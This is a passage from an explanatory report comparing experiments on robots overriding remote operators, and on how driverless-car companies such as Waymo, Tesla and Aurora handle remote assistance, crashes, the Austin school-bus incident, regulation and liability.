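Under robot steering and full takeover, a steady beep indicated that the robot had control, and the participant could take it back by pushing the joystick. To stop control from flipping back and forth, the software ignored attempts to do so for the first five seconds of a takeover and did not intervene again for five seconds after the participant regained control.

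Of the 39 people who took part, 32 remained in the analysis.

| | Sound warnings | Robot steering | Full takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the analysis | 10 | 11 | 11 |
| Median time | 6.58 min | 7.27 min | 6.4 min |
| Median workload (from 6 to 42) | 13.5 | 19 | 21 |
| Median rating of usefulness (from 1 to 7) | 5.87 | 4 | 5 |
| Median number of times per minute that the participant reclaimed control | – | 4.6 | 6.84 |

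The differences in time were not statistically significant (*p* = 0.805). If the three arrangements were equally fast, about 80 per cent of such experiments would still show differences at least this large by chance, and researchers usually call a result significant only if this figure is below 5 per cent. The thesis also reports a test statistic of *F* = 110 for the total time, which cannot be right because a value that large would give a *p* close to zero. The similar medians fit the reported *p* much better than they fit this *F*.

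The robot overrode participants in every group. It slowed down within 0.8 m of a wall or obstacle, and at 0.2 m it braked and backed away. The experiment therefore compares three ways of getting around an obstacle once the robot has protected itself. Because no group drove without this protection, the result does not mean that overrides make no difference. The thesis does not report collisions, so it also cannot show how well the protection worked.

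Participants were also only partly unaware of the hazards. They had practised with visible obstacles, and the instructions told them that the house contained invisible ones, so they had reason to drive carefully even though they did not know where the obstacles were. The operator in the van who trusts an outdated floor plan has no such reason, and would probably drive faster and respond later.

The groups differed in the information they received as well as in who steered. The sound warnings indicated an obstacle's distance and side, starting at 0.8 m. The other two groups heard a steady beep that started at 0.4 m and indicated neither. If participants did well with warnings, it may have been because of the extra information rather than the freedom to steer. A fourth group with directional beeps and robot steering would have separated the two effects.

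Dudzińska and Herskind describe a trend in favour of sound warnings across all their measures, although the takeover group had the lowest median time. The only significant difference was in rated usefulness, between sound warnings and robot steering. They tested seven questionnaire scores, so if the arrangements made no difference and the scores were independent, there would still be about a 30 per cent chance of at least one significant result.

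Participants used the joystick to reclaim control about once every 13 seconds under robot steering and once every 9 seconds under full takeover. This was probably partly because the robot had no information about which circle they were heading for, so it could keep circling an obstacle until they intervened. Dudzińska and Herskind doubt that the two rates are comparable, because any joystick movement, even accidental, ended a full takeover. Even the lower rate means more than 30 interventions in a typical run, which suggests that the robot's route often did not suit the participant.

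The seven exclusions matter for mission success. Software crashes spoiled three runs with sound warnings, and three people could not master the controls. In the seventh, the robot got stuck so badly that the participant could no longer control it. Excluding that run makes sense when comparing driving times, but for a rescue service it would be the most important result in the experiment, because the mission failed.

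With 10 or 11 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only large differences, of about 1.3 standard deviations or more. If run times have a standard deviation of two minutes, an arrangement would have to save more than two and a half minutes to be reliably detected. A saving of one minute, which could matter to someone under rubble, would probably be missed. Many participants also lost time by trying to reach the yellow circle from the wrong side, which added variation unrelated to the arrangements.

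### A safety filter with and without further help

Measuring what an override adds requires some runs without one. Guler and colleagues included such runs in the trial of their barrier filter for robot arms. Ten people wearing virtual-reality headsets used handheld controllers to move a simulated arm. They had three minutes to pick up three cubes from among obstacles and put them in a basket. A run failed if they ran out of time, dropped a cube out of reach or had more than five collisions.

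Each person made five attempts under each of six arrangements, for 300 attempts in all. The arrangements combined three obstacle-avoidance settings (none, a soft penalty for coming close to obstacles, and the strict filter) with two control modes. The arm either followed the person's commands alone or blended them with its own guidance towards the cubes.

The strict filter without guidance had the fewest collisions. Guidance tended to cause more collisions when the arm had either no obstacle avoidance or only the soft penalty. Among the three arrangements with guidance, the strict filter again had the fewest. Guler and colleagues do not claim that these differences are statistically significant, because ten people are too few. Still, the pattern fits the idea that blocking dangerous movements reduced collisions, while guidance sometimes pulled the arm towards obstacles that the person was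 steering around.

The success rate varied much less. It was around 80 per cent under most arrangements and lower only when guidance was combined with the soft penalty. The median was slightly but not significantly higher with the filter alone. Fewer collisions did not produce clearly more successes, partly because the rule for failure counted a run with four collisions as a success, the same as a run with none. A search robot might not survive its first collision.

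Guidance with the soft penalty appeared to be the fastest, even though it failed most often. Guler and colleagues measured time only in successful runs, and they attribute its apparent speed to the exclusion of failed runs. Leaving out failures can lower the average time. For example, if five runs would take 100, 120, 140, 190 and 250 seconds and the limit is 180 seconds, the three successful runs average 120 seconds, while all five would have averaged 160.

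Tests without a person showed another conflict between measures. When the arm followed a fixed path among slowly moving cylinders, it averaged 13.4 collisions per run with no avoidance, 1.6 with the soft penalty and 2.1 with the strict filter. But collisions with the filter were shorter and shallower, so the arm spent less time in contact than with the penalty. The arm's joints also moved more jerkily with the filter, which could matter if it were carrying something fragile.

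In all these tests, the software knew the exact shape and position of every obstacle. The filter never stopped the arm for an obstacle that wasn't there or missed a real one, so the results show what a filter can do with perfect information. The participants could also see the obstacles on their screens, and their collisions came from misjudging movements in a crowded space.

### Help when the operator has a clear view

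In one experiment with a real robot and a well-placed operator, assistance saved effort but did not improve safety. *Teleoperator-Aware and CBF-Based Adaptive Nonlinear MPC for Shared Autonomy in Obstacle Avoidance* (Sambhus, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) describes how ten people guided a four-legged robot past ten cylinders in an 8.1 by 5.4 metre laboratory. The software planned a route while predicting how the person would use the joystick. The robot followed a blend of the software's command and the person's. The software's share was 30 per cent, falling to 10 per cent whenever the person moved the joystick. Each person made two runs with full manual control and two with assistance. In a fifth run, ropes that the robot's lidar could not detect hung in the way.

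| | Manual control | With assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the run in which the operator used the joystick | 88% | 42% |
| Effort, based on the size of the joystick commands | 0.249 | 0.122 |
| Mean time | 24.6 s | 26.4 s |
| Mean of the smallest distance to an obstacle | 0.45 m | 0.44 m |
| Mean time closer than the 0.5 m safety distance | 1.5 s | 1.8 s |

Assistance cut the operators' effort by 51 per cent. The differences in time and distance were not significant, and on average the robot stayed no further from obstacles with assistance than without it. The measured distances are also imprecise. Sambhus and colleagues estimate that a typical error in the robot's heading could shift the measured position of a distant obstacle by about 15 cm, while the two average distances differ by only 1 cm.

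The robot hit nothing in any of the 50 runs. This is limited evidence of safety, because the ten participants made only 20 runs in the standard assisted condition. Even if the true chance of a collision were 14 per cent per run, there would be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing none in 20 independent runs. The manual runs were also free of collisions, so the results do not show that the assistance prevented any. The operators stood beside the course with an unobstructed view, so the experiment tested convenience more than protection from unseen hazards.

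Nine of the ten operators said they would prefer assistance when operating the robot for long periods, such as eight hours a day. If assistance reduces fatigue, it could indirectly improve safety, since tired operators make more mistakes, but the runs lasted less than half a minute, which was too short to test this.

Sambhus and colleagues found a clear benefit from assistance only when they replaced the human operators with simulated ones, whose commands they could make more or less erratic. The most erratic operators reached the target in 5 of 10 runs on their own and in all 10 with assistance. The most consistent ones came within 0.5 m of an obstacle in all 10 runs on their own, because they considered only their next step, and in none with assistance. These results support the idea that assistance helps more when the operator is worse. However, the simulated operators erred because they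 chose at random or looked only one step ahead, not because an obstacle was missing from their view.

### Hazards that the robot cannot detect

In the robot-dog experiment, the operators knew about the ropes but the robot had no information about them, which is the reverse of the usual problem. Using the joystick cut the robot's share of the blended control to 10 per cent, so the operators could steer around the ropes with little resistance, and they did so without a collision. A robot with the authority to override them and keep to its own route might have walked into the ropes.

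In *Sharing but Not Caring*, Kalliokoski, Center and colleagues (2025) tested a similar situation at greater length. Participants in virtual-reality headsets guided a simulated robot through a forest with pools of dumped toxic waste. The robot could find its own way to the goal, but it could not detect the pools or the people standing along the path. The software delayed the participants' commands by one second to imitate a slow connection.

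Each participant tried two methods. With switching, the robot drove until the participant pressed a button and steered it manually. With shared control, the robot always drove, but the participant could shift its planned path left or right. In the first experiment, a green glow marked the waste. In the second, participants heard a sound like a Geiger counter's and also had to report animals they spotted. Twenty people completed each experiment.

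| | Shared control | Switching |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: exposure to waste | 55.4 | 53.3 |
| Experiment 1: time | 283 s | 287 s |
| Experiment 1: workload | 48.5 | 50.9 |
| Experiment 2: exposure to waste | 72.7 | 79.3 |
| Experiment 2: time | 324 s | 335 s |
| Experiment 2: workload | 50.6 | 50.3 |

None of these differences was significant, and the participants split almost evenly over which method they preferred. Kalliokoski and colleagues also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how likely the results are under two hypotheses. A factor of 0.2 means that the results are five times as likely if the methods are equivalent as under the alternative hypothesis. Most of the factors were between about 0.17 and 0.25, which is positive evidence that the methods perform alike, not just a failure to find a difference. The evidence was weakest for exposure in the second experiment, with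 a factor of 0.35.

The comparison included neither full manual control nor an override, so it does not show whether either tested method is better than no assistance. It suggests that when the operator knows about a hazard the robot cannot detect, being able to redirect the robot matters more than how the operator does it. Some participants found shifting the path easier than steering with a one-second delay. This is a plausible advantage when the link is slow, although it did not appear in the averages.

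Kalliokoski and colleagues also left out 12 of their 52 recruits, who could not finish both tasks without taking off the headset. As with the stuck robot in Aalborg, excluding these cases makes the conditions easier to compare but omits a kind of failure that would matter at work.

### Letting the robot decide when to take over

Older experiments tested whether a robot should be able to switch between manual and autonomous driving during a mission. In their review of this work, Dudzińska and Herskind cite a 2004 experiment by Brookshire, Singh and Simmons in which a team of robots assembled a structure. The robots succeeded more often under remote control, or a mix of remote and autonomous control, than under autonomy alone, and the mix was faster than remote control. The Idaho group found that participants could use its four driving modes to find objects in a search task. But Baker and Yanco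 observed that search operators rarely changed modes even when doing so would have helped, which is why Dudzińska and Herskind let their robot take over by itself.

Chiou, Bieksaite and colleagues (2016), in *Experimental analysis of a variable autonomy framework*, made the comparison fairer by impairing both the robot and the operator. In a simulated maze, noise disrupted the robot's laser in one area, and in another the operator had to judge whether pairs of drawings showed the same object from different angles. Participants drove by joystick, clicked destinations on a map for the robot to reach by itself, or switched between the two whenever they liked. According to the group's later paper, switching outperformed either method alone in various circumstances.

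That later paper contains the office-search experiment and a simulation in which 16 of the earlier participants returned to the maze, with the same software for switching control between the operator and the robot.

| Experiment | Who could change the driver | Mean time | Collisions in all runs | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated maze, 16 people | Operator only | 419 s | 10 | 43.6 |
| Simulated maze, 16 people | Operator or software | 374 s | 6 | 33.2 |
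| Simulated maze, 16 people | Software only | 392 s | 13 | 28.9 |
| Real offices, 12 people | Nobody (joystick throughout) | 366 s | 3 | 38.9 |
| Real offices, 12 people | Operator only | 328 s | 1 | 25.9 |
| Real offices, 12 people | Operator or software | 350 s | 1 | 29.9 |

In the maze, operators were significantly faster and reported less workload when the software could also switch control between them and the robot. This advantage disappeared in the offices, which Chiou and colleagues attribute to operators and software competing for control. Practice may also have exaggerated the benefit in the maze, because the figures for operator-only switching came from the participants' first visit, seven months earlier. The office comparison is more trustworthy because each person tried all three arrangements in a rotated order. There, operators who could hand the driving to the robot were significantly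 faster than those who had only a joystick.

The collision counts differ too little to rank the arrangements. Chiou and colleagues combined them with time by adding ten seconds for each collision, and the size of this penalty can decide which arrangement scores best. In the maze, software-only switching was 26 seconds faster per run than operator-only switching but had three more collisions in 16 runs. It scored better with the ten-second penalty, but operator-only switching would score better with a penalty above about 140 seconds. A penalty that large is too high for a scraped bumper but far too low for a collision that strands the robot in a collapsed building.

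The office search also came closest to measuring what a rescue needs. After visiting each room, operators marked on a paper plan where they had found a victim and a hazard sign, whether the victim was alive and which route the robot had taken. They made an average of 0.83 mistakes when only they could switch control between themselves and the software, 1.42 with the joystick alone and 1.5 when the software could intervene. The differences were not statistically significant, but a larger study should keep this measure, because a robot's quick and undamaged return does not help a survivor if the operator was too busy struggling for control to mark the right room.

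### What the experiments jointly support

The studies differ in whether the operator was unaware of the hazard, whether a collision ended the run, and whether the robot could be wrong. These differences determine how much each study shows about overrides.

| Study | Was the operator unaware? | Did a collision end the run? | Could the robot be wrong? | Effect on safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dudzińska and Herskind | Partly: obstacles were invisible, but participants expected them | No, the robot braked in every group | Not about obstacles, as far as anyone noticed, but it did not know the destination | Not reported |
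| Guler and colleagues | No | Only after more than five | No, it knew every obstacle in advance | Fewest collisions with the filter alone |
| Sambhus and colleagues | No, they had a clear view | No collisions happened | Yes, in the run with ropes | No difference in clearance |
| Kalliokoski and colleagues | No, the robot was | No, exposure added up | Yes, it could not detect the waste | No significant difference |
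| Chiou and colleagues, maze | No, but they were distracted | No | Yes, its laser was noisy | No significant difference |
| Chiou and colleagues, offices | No, but they saw only a camera picture and a map | No | Yes, a box was missing from its map and shiny surfaces confused its laser | No significant difference |

Only the Aalborg participants drove towards obstacles that they could not see, and their robot always braked, so none of these experiments measures how many collisions an automatic stop prevents, or how many missions it saves, when the operator is unaware. The lack of a significant safety benefit is weak evidence against overrides, because most operators in the other studies could avoid the hazards themselves. If operators crash in 1 per cent of runs, even a perfect stop prevents only one crash per hundred runs, and an experiment with ten people is too small to detect that effect.

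The trial with a crowded workspace fits this explanation. Collisions were common there, and the strict filter seemed to reduce them while leaving the person in charge of where the arm went. Arrangements in which the robot chose the route did less well. The guidance towards the cubes tended to add collisions, the Aalborg participants kept reclaiming control, and the office searchers fought with the software. The samples are small and the tasks differ, so the pattern is unproven, but it favours overrides that block a dangerous movement over those that choose the route.

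Assistance reduced effort or workload in several studies, but not in all of them. It halved joystick use on the robot dog, and operators found the office search easier when they could hand over the driving. In the toxic forest, neither method was less demanding than the other. In Aalborg, the median workload was higher with robot control than with warnings, though not significantly. Assistance seems to save effort when the robot goes where the operator wants, but otherwise it adds work.

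No study ended a run at the first collision, so the completion rates and times mostly leave out the largest benefit a stop could have, which is that the robot survives to finish the mission. They do include all the time lost to slowing and detours. Overrides therefore look worse for mission success than they would in a collapsed building. The perfect obstacle data in the filter trial has the opposite effect, because a real robot would also stop for curtains and dust.

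A more direct experiment would hide obstacles without announcing them, let some participants drive without automatic braking, and end the run when the robot hits something solid. It would also include harmless objects that the robot mistakes for hazards, to measure the drawbacks of unneeded overrides. If automatic braking reduced the share of wrecked robots from 20 to 5 per cent, each group would need roughly 80 runs to show the difference reliably. Truly hidden obstacles might make the difference much larger. In Koide and Miura's test, walkers bumped into a hidden box two times out of three. If remote drivers hit unseen obstacles as often, and automatic braking cut the rate to 10 per cent, about a dozen runs in each group would usually be enough.

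## Driverless cars and their remote helpers

Companies that run driverless taxis and trucks employ people who help remotely when a vehicle gets stuck or its software is uncertain. Most let these helpers only advise, but Tesla also lets them drive.

In remote driving, a distant person steers, accelerates and brakes, as the search robot's operator does. In remote assistance, the vehicle drives itself and a distant person advises it. A remotely driven car needs override authority to reject a command that would take it into a fence, whereas a car that only receives advice is already in control and can ignore the advice. Ignoring advice is not strictly an override, because advice is not a command, but it protects people in the same way.

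### What the companies told the Senate

On 3 February 2026, US senator Edward Markey sent seven companies 14 questions about their remote staff. Interiano (2026) replied for Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, in *Aurora’s Responses to Request for Information*. Aurora's remote staff cannot steer, brake or accelerate a truck, and the truck follows their suggestions only if it can find a safe way to do so. The table summarises all seven companies' letters.

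| Company | What remote staff may do | What the vehicle may do in response |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice | Act on it only if and when that is safe |
| May Mobility | Suggest a driving choice, or approve one the vehicle proposes | Reject, adjust or delay it |
| Motional | Approve the vehicle's plan or suggest another path | Stay put if it detects a safety risk, such as an object in the path |
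| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | Override input that could create a safety risk |
| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths | Reject the suggestion |
| Zoox | Assess the scene or suggest a path | Decide whether and how to follow the guidance |
| Tesla | Give advice, change the path, nudge the car a short distance or, as a last resort, drive it | Grant or withhold direct control, and enforce a speed limit |

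In an example from Waymo, a remote assistant suggested a path, but the car detected a cyclist about to enter it and waited. When the road cleared, the car backed up to make space, and the assistant proposed that it rejoin the road, which it did. The first suggestion was reasonable when the assistant made it, and the car adjusted for what had changed since.

Zoox also says that its car would not follow guidance that conflicts with its actual surroundings, even if delay had made the assistant's picture out of date. This is the main advantage of remote assistance over remote driving. If the link fails altogether, a remotely assisted car can stop or pull over by itself, whereas a remotely driven car is left without a driver.

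Advice can also make a vehicle less cautious. May Mobility's assistants can approve a manoeuvre outside the vehicle's pre-approved driving behaviour. The vehicle still checks the manoeuvre, but it would not have done it without the approval, so a wrong approval is more dangerous than a wrong suggestion to wait.

Requests for help can become rarer as the software improves. Motional reports that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6 per cent. These are shares of all interactions, so they do not show how often a car needs help. Waymo has about 70 assistants on duty at a time for more than 3,000 cars, or over 40 cars per assistant. It says its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before an assistant answers.

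These are the companies' own descriptions, and the letters give no figures for how often a vehicle rejects advice or how often it should have. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, notes that all seven companies also refused to disclose how often their staff intervene. The report says every company claimed its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but Tesla's letter contains no such claim. That letter describes limits on when and how fast a remote person may drive, but no check on where that person steers.

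### Tesla's remote drivers

Tesla told Markey that its staff take direct control only in rare cases, after every other kind of help has failed. They do so to move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it. A remote driver can take over only at 2 mph (3 km/h) or less, and only if the car's automated system grants access. The car then limits its speed to 10 mph (16 km/h).

Tesla's letter also describes a "safety envelope" around all remote actions. The car must be stationary before a remote driver starts. Software limits speed and acceleration, and checks the connection and the car's condition before accepting commands. The letter does not mention obstacle detection or automatic braking as part of the envelope.

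Three crashes under remote control have become public. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* draws on reports Tesla filed with the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

| Date and place | Why the car needed help | What it hit | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | The automated system would not move forward | A metal fence, after climbing a kerb | 8 mph |
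| January 2026, Austin | A safety monitor in the car asked for help with navigation | A temporary construction barricade | 9 mph |
| May 2026, Houston | The car had stopped on a dead-end street | A tree stump, after entering a grassy slope | 2 mph |

The Houston crash damaged property but injured nobody. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* adds that both Austin cars had a safety monitor behind the wheel and no passengers.

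Neither Tesla's letter nor the published accounts of the crashes state whether any onboard collision avoidance was active. The crashes could therefore have happened because the car had no authority to stop, had the authority but missed the hazard, or braked too late. The accounts also do not establish what the remote drivers could see. Tesla calls the stump "hidden" but does not specify whether the remote driver, the car's cameras or both failed to detect it.

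All three crashes happened below 10 mph, so the speed limit did not prevent them, but it did limit the damage they could do. A car at 9 mph has about 20 times the kinetic energy of the same car at 2 mph. At 9 mph, a car travels 6 m in the 1.5 seconds assumed earlier for a remote operator to respond, but only 0.4 m in the 0.1 seconds assumed for onboard software. Automatic braking would therefore have an advantage even at parking speeds, provided the car detected the obstacle.

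A rescue can require taking some authority away from the software. In the July 2025 case, the automated system would not proceed, and the takeover would have achieved nothing if the system could have blocked the remote driver's commands for the same reason. But the company can disable the software's ability to reject a route without disabling its emergency stop. The car could then follow a command to leave a blocked lane and still brake for a fence.

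This division is harder to make if the car stopped because it detected an obstacle that was not there, since the remote driver then has to cancel the stop. As with the search robot's curtain, the driver's approval should cover only the falsely detected obstacle, so that the car still brakes for a fence behind it.

In each of the two Austin crashes, the remote driver, the safety monitor in the driver's seat and possibly the software could have braked. It is unclear from the accounts whether the monitors tried to. A company that puts several safeguards in one car has to make clear who is watching for obstacles after a handover, or each may rely on the others.

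Waymo has built a much narrower tool for moving a car. If one of its cars has stopped partly in the traffic lane of a fast road, a specially trained employee can prompt it to move a short distance onto the shoulder. The car moves at 2 mph with the steering at fixed angles. Waymo told Markey that nobody had used the tool outside training. The Houston crash shows that a car can still hit something at 2 mph, but the low speed leaves more time to stop and reduces the damage.

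Three crashes are not enough to show how dangerous Tesla's remote driving is. Electrek points out that every remote intervention in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision, but crash reports leave out interventions that ended safely. Tesla has not published how many times remote drivers have taken over. Three crashes would be a rate of 10 per cent if they had done so 30 times, but 0.1 per cent if they had done so 3,000 times.

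### The school bus in Austin

A Waymo car illegally passed a school bus on 12 January 2026. The car was allowed to reject advice from remote helpers. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account based partly on video.

At about 7:55 in the morning, the school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up pupils. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms, the signs that swing out from its side, were extended. Texas law requires drivers approaching a bus showing these signals to stop and stay stopped. The Waymo car, which had nobody in it, came from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop.

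Three other cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car's software sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus before the assistant, who was in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove on past the extended stop arms, and a car behind it followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus while it was stopped, and none crashed.

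Neither the lack of a US driving licence nor outdated information from a slow connection is likely to explain the assistant's wrong answer, though Markey's office asks about both. The Waymo assistants without US licences work in the Philippines, and this one was in Michigan. Waymo puts the median one-way delay to its US centres at about 150 milliseconds, and the stop arms were still out when the car drove past, so an ordinary delay could not have made a correct answer wrong. A frozen or unclear picture might have misled the assistant, but the NTSB has not reported what the assistant saw.

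The NTSB has not determined a probable cause, despite the headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026). It intends to issue recommendations after investigating this and similar incidents. The safety researcher Philip Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would mean 2027 or early 2028.

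Waymo cars had already passed school buses without any bad advice. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted, traces those incidents to a conflict between two aims of the software. The cars were supposed to stay stopped for a school bus with active signals, but also to avoid blocking priority vehicles, which include school buses. After a software update in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior, some calculated that they were in the bus's way and moved off.

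Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations connected with the fault and no collisions. Between 5 and 17 November 2025, it installed a fix in all 3,067 affected cars so that staying stopped for a bus took priority over moving out of the way. The Austin incident happened eight weeks after the company finished installing the fix. Such a priority rule works only if the software correctly classifies the bus's signals as active, and the car in Austin had requested help to determine whether they were.

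According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), NHTSA opened a further investigation on 9 November 2026, covering 2,895 cars. The agency is examining whether the fix was adequate, because most of the incidents happened after Waymo had installed it. The causes of these later incidents are still undetermined, so the January case does not show that wrong advice caused the others. Illegal passing is also common among human drivers, who committed the vast majority of the thousands of violations that Austin's school district recorded in the school year, according to School Bus Fleet.

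### When the robot is unsure

Authority to reject advice helps only if the vehicle has evidence against it. In the cyclist example, the car had detected a specific object in its path. In Austin, the software was uncertain about the signals and had referred the question to a person. It was allowed to reject the person's answer but may have had no reason to.

Checking the planned path for objects might not have helped either, because the bus was on the other side of the road and the car's own lane may have been clear. The law requires drivers to wait even when nobody is in the way, because a child might run out from behind the bus. Software that rejects advice only when it predicts a collision can therefore accept advice to break a law meant to prevent collisions.

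How much weight the answer deserves can be calculated. Suppose that an assistant wrongly answers "No" for 2 per cent of buses with active signals and correctly answers "No" for 98 per cent of the others. If the car's software puts the chance of active signals at 50 per cent before it asks, Bayes' rule gives the chance after a "No":

(0.5 × 0.02) / (0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.98) = 0.02.

Suppose also that the expected loss from passing a bus with active signals is 100 times the loss from waiting. Under the expected-loss rule used for the search robot, the car should wait unless the chance of active signals is below 1 per cent.

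| Chance of active signals before asking | Chance after a "No" | Best response |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.5% | Drive on |
| 50% | 2% | Wait |
| 90% | 16% | Wait |
| 99% | 67% | Wait |

With these invented but plausible figures, even a highly reliable assistant should not be able to release a car whose own estimate was 50 per cent. A second "No" would reduce the chance from 2 to about 0.04 per cent if the two assistants made mistakes independently, but they might not, since both would look at the same pictures. A different camera angle or a few more seconds of video would make the second opinion more useful.

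The wording of the question also matters. The Austin question combined two facts, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active, so "No" could mean either was false. Separate questions would show which one the assistant was denying. If the assistant denied that the vehicle was a bus but the software was almost certain it was, the car would have a specific reason to distrust the reply. An "I can't tell" option would also let the assistant avoid giving a confident answer when the picture is unclear.

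The car could also have treated uncertain signals as active and waited for the bus to leave, which usually takes about a minute. But a car that mistakes a parked bus for a loading one could block the lane for hours, so it would eventually need help. A second person or sensor should then confirm that the way is clear, as suggested earlier for stops that protect bystanders.

The Austin assistant's error also affected the car differently from a remote driver's error, because one word from an assistant can allow the car to complete a manoeuvre alone. A remote driver who mistakes a fence for open road has to keep steering towards it, and may notice the mistake on the way. Waymo says its assistants usually deal with a request within seconds and then return to a pool to await the next one. It also measures how correct their answers are and how long they take. Short exchanges let a few assistants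 serve many cars, but leave them little time to notice an error.

### Rules for the machine and the remote person

The United States has no federal standards for remote assistance, according to Markey's office. Each company therefore sets its own limit on delay, and average one-way delays range from about 100 to 300 milliseconds. Federal law does give NHTSA some influence over these systems. The agency collects crash reports, oversees recalls and can attach conditions to exemptions. Zoox, for example, operates under an exemption that expressly permits remote guidance and sets requirements for training and reporting.

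The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium also published a voluntary industry guide in 2023. As Interiano summarises it, a remote assistant may give information or advice but may not perform safety-critical driving tasks. The vehicle's automated system is responsible for the manoeuvre and alone determines how to carry out a suggestion safely.

Waymo reports that the inspection company TÜV SÜD audited its remote assistance in 2025 and confirmed that it followed this guide. The audit covered training, daily operations and whether staff advised the cars instead of driving them. The Austin incident was consistent with the guide on this last point, because the assistant only answered a question. Meeting the definition of remote assistance does not ensure that a car handles a wrong answer well.

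European rules deal more directly with remote driving. Germany's ordinance on remotely driven vehicles took effect on 1 December 2025 for a five-year trial. It allows remote driving on public roads within approved operating areas and requires the vehicle to bring itself to a low-risk state if the link fails. German traffic law in general makes a vehicle's keeper liable for injuries the vehicle causes, whoever is driving, so a victim need not first prove whether the remote driver or the software was at fault.

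The Law Commission of England and Wales advised the British government on remote driving in 2023, but its recommendations are not law. It said remote drivers should not be liable for events beyond their control, such as those caused by faulty equipment. It proposed that the company face penalties in such cases and that victims receive compensation without having to prove fault. It also recommended a ban on driving vehicles in Britain from overseas, because British authorities would struggle to enforce the law abroad.

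The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, would cover many ground robots but not ordinary road vehicles, which have their own approval rules. It requires remotely controlled mobile machinery to stop automatically if its driver loses control, if it detects a fault in a safety-related part, or if an expected signal does not arrive in time. The search robot would have to stop if its link failed, but an attentive operator's order to drive into the fallen beam, sent over a working link, would probably not trigger any of these stops.

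Rules for lost links are easier to write than rules for mistaken commands. A machine can detect that no signal has arrived for half a second, and an inspector can test its response by switching off the transmitter. There is no such simple test for a mistaken command, and a law requiring machines to refuse every command they classify as dangerous would also stop the search robot at the curtain.

### Who answers for an override

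If a vehicle makes the final decision, the company that designed it should be responsible when the vehicle wrongly accepts or rejects advice. In Austin, Waymo chose the question, trained the assistant or had a contractor do so, and set the conditions under which a "No" would let the car proceed. According to the preliminary account, the assistant made the immediate mistake, but only the company could have required a second opinion.

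Companies also hold the assistants accountable for mistakes. Waymo told Markey that it withdraws an assistant's certification immediately after a mistake and requires retraining before that person returns to live work. May Mobility coaches staff who handle a session badly, and dismisses them if the problem persists or is serious enough. These measures may catch careless workers, but they don't fix confusing questions or vehicles that give too much weight to a single answer.

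Responsibility is more evenly divided in remote driving. A remote driver who steers into a visible fence has made an error that a driver on board could also make. If the company withheld automatic braking or an adequate picture, it contributed to the crash. If someone switched automatic braking off, the person who authorised that should answer for its absence. Slavkovik and colleagues propose that whoever overrules a machine's refusal takes on the liability. This is fair only if that person received the reason for the refusal and could have understood it in time.

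If a remotely driven car brakes on a rail crossing for an obstacle that isn't there, the company should be liable for the stop and for any failure to give the remote driver a quick way to cancel it. Companies should be liable for both unneeded overrides and missed ones, because liability for only one kind would encourage them to design cars that make more of the other.

Assigning responsibility in any of these cases requires a record of what each side had to go on. The companies keep different records:

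- Aurora records each session from the moment an assistant opens the software.
- May Mobility adds every proposal to the vehicle's log and records the assistants' screens, but does not keep the raw data it streams to them after a session ends.
- Tesla logs all remote actions.
- Zoox records and logs everything its assistants enter.

Investigators can tell from a command log that a remote driver turned left, but not whether the driver's screen showed a fence in the vehicle's path. They also need records of the video the driver saw and its delay, the obstacles the vehicle had detected, and why it carried out or rejected the command.

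Public crash reports have begun to include some of this information. Tesla listed the Houston driver as remote, which it had not done in any other report, including those on the two Austin crashes. If Tesla also reported whether automatic braking was active and whether it engaged before impact, readers could tell whether its cars had failed to detect the fence, barricade and stump or had lacked the authority to stop for them.
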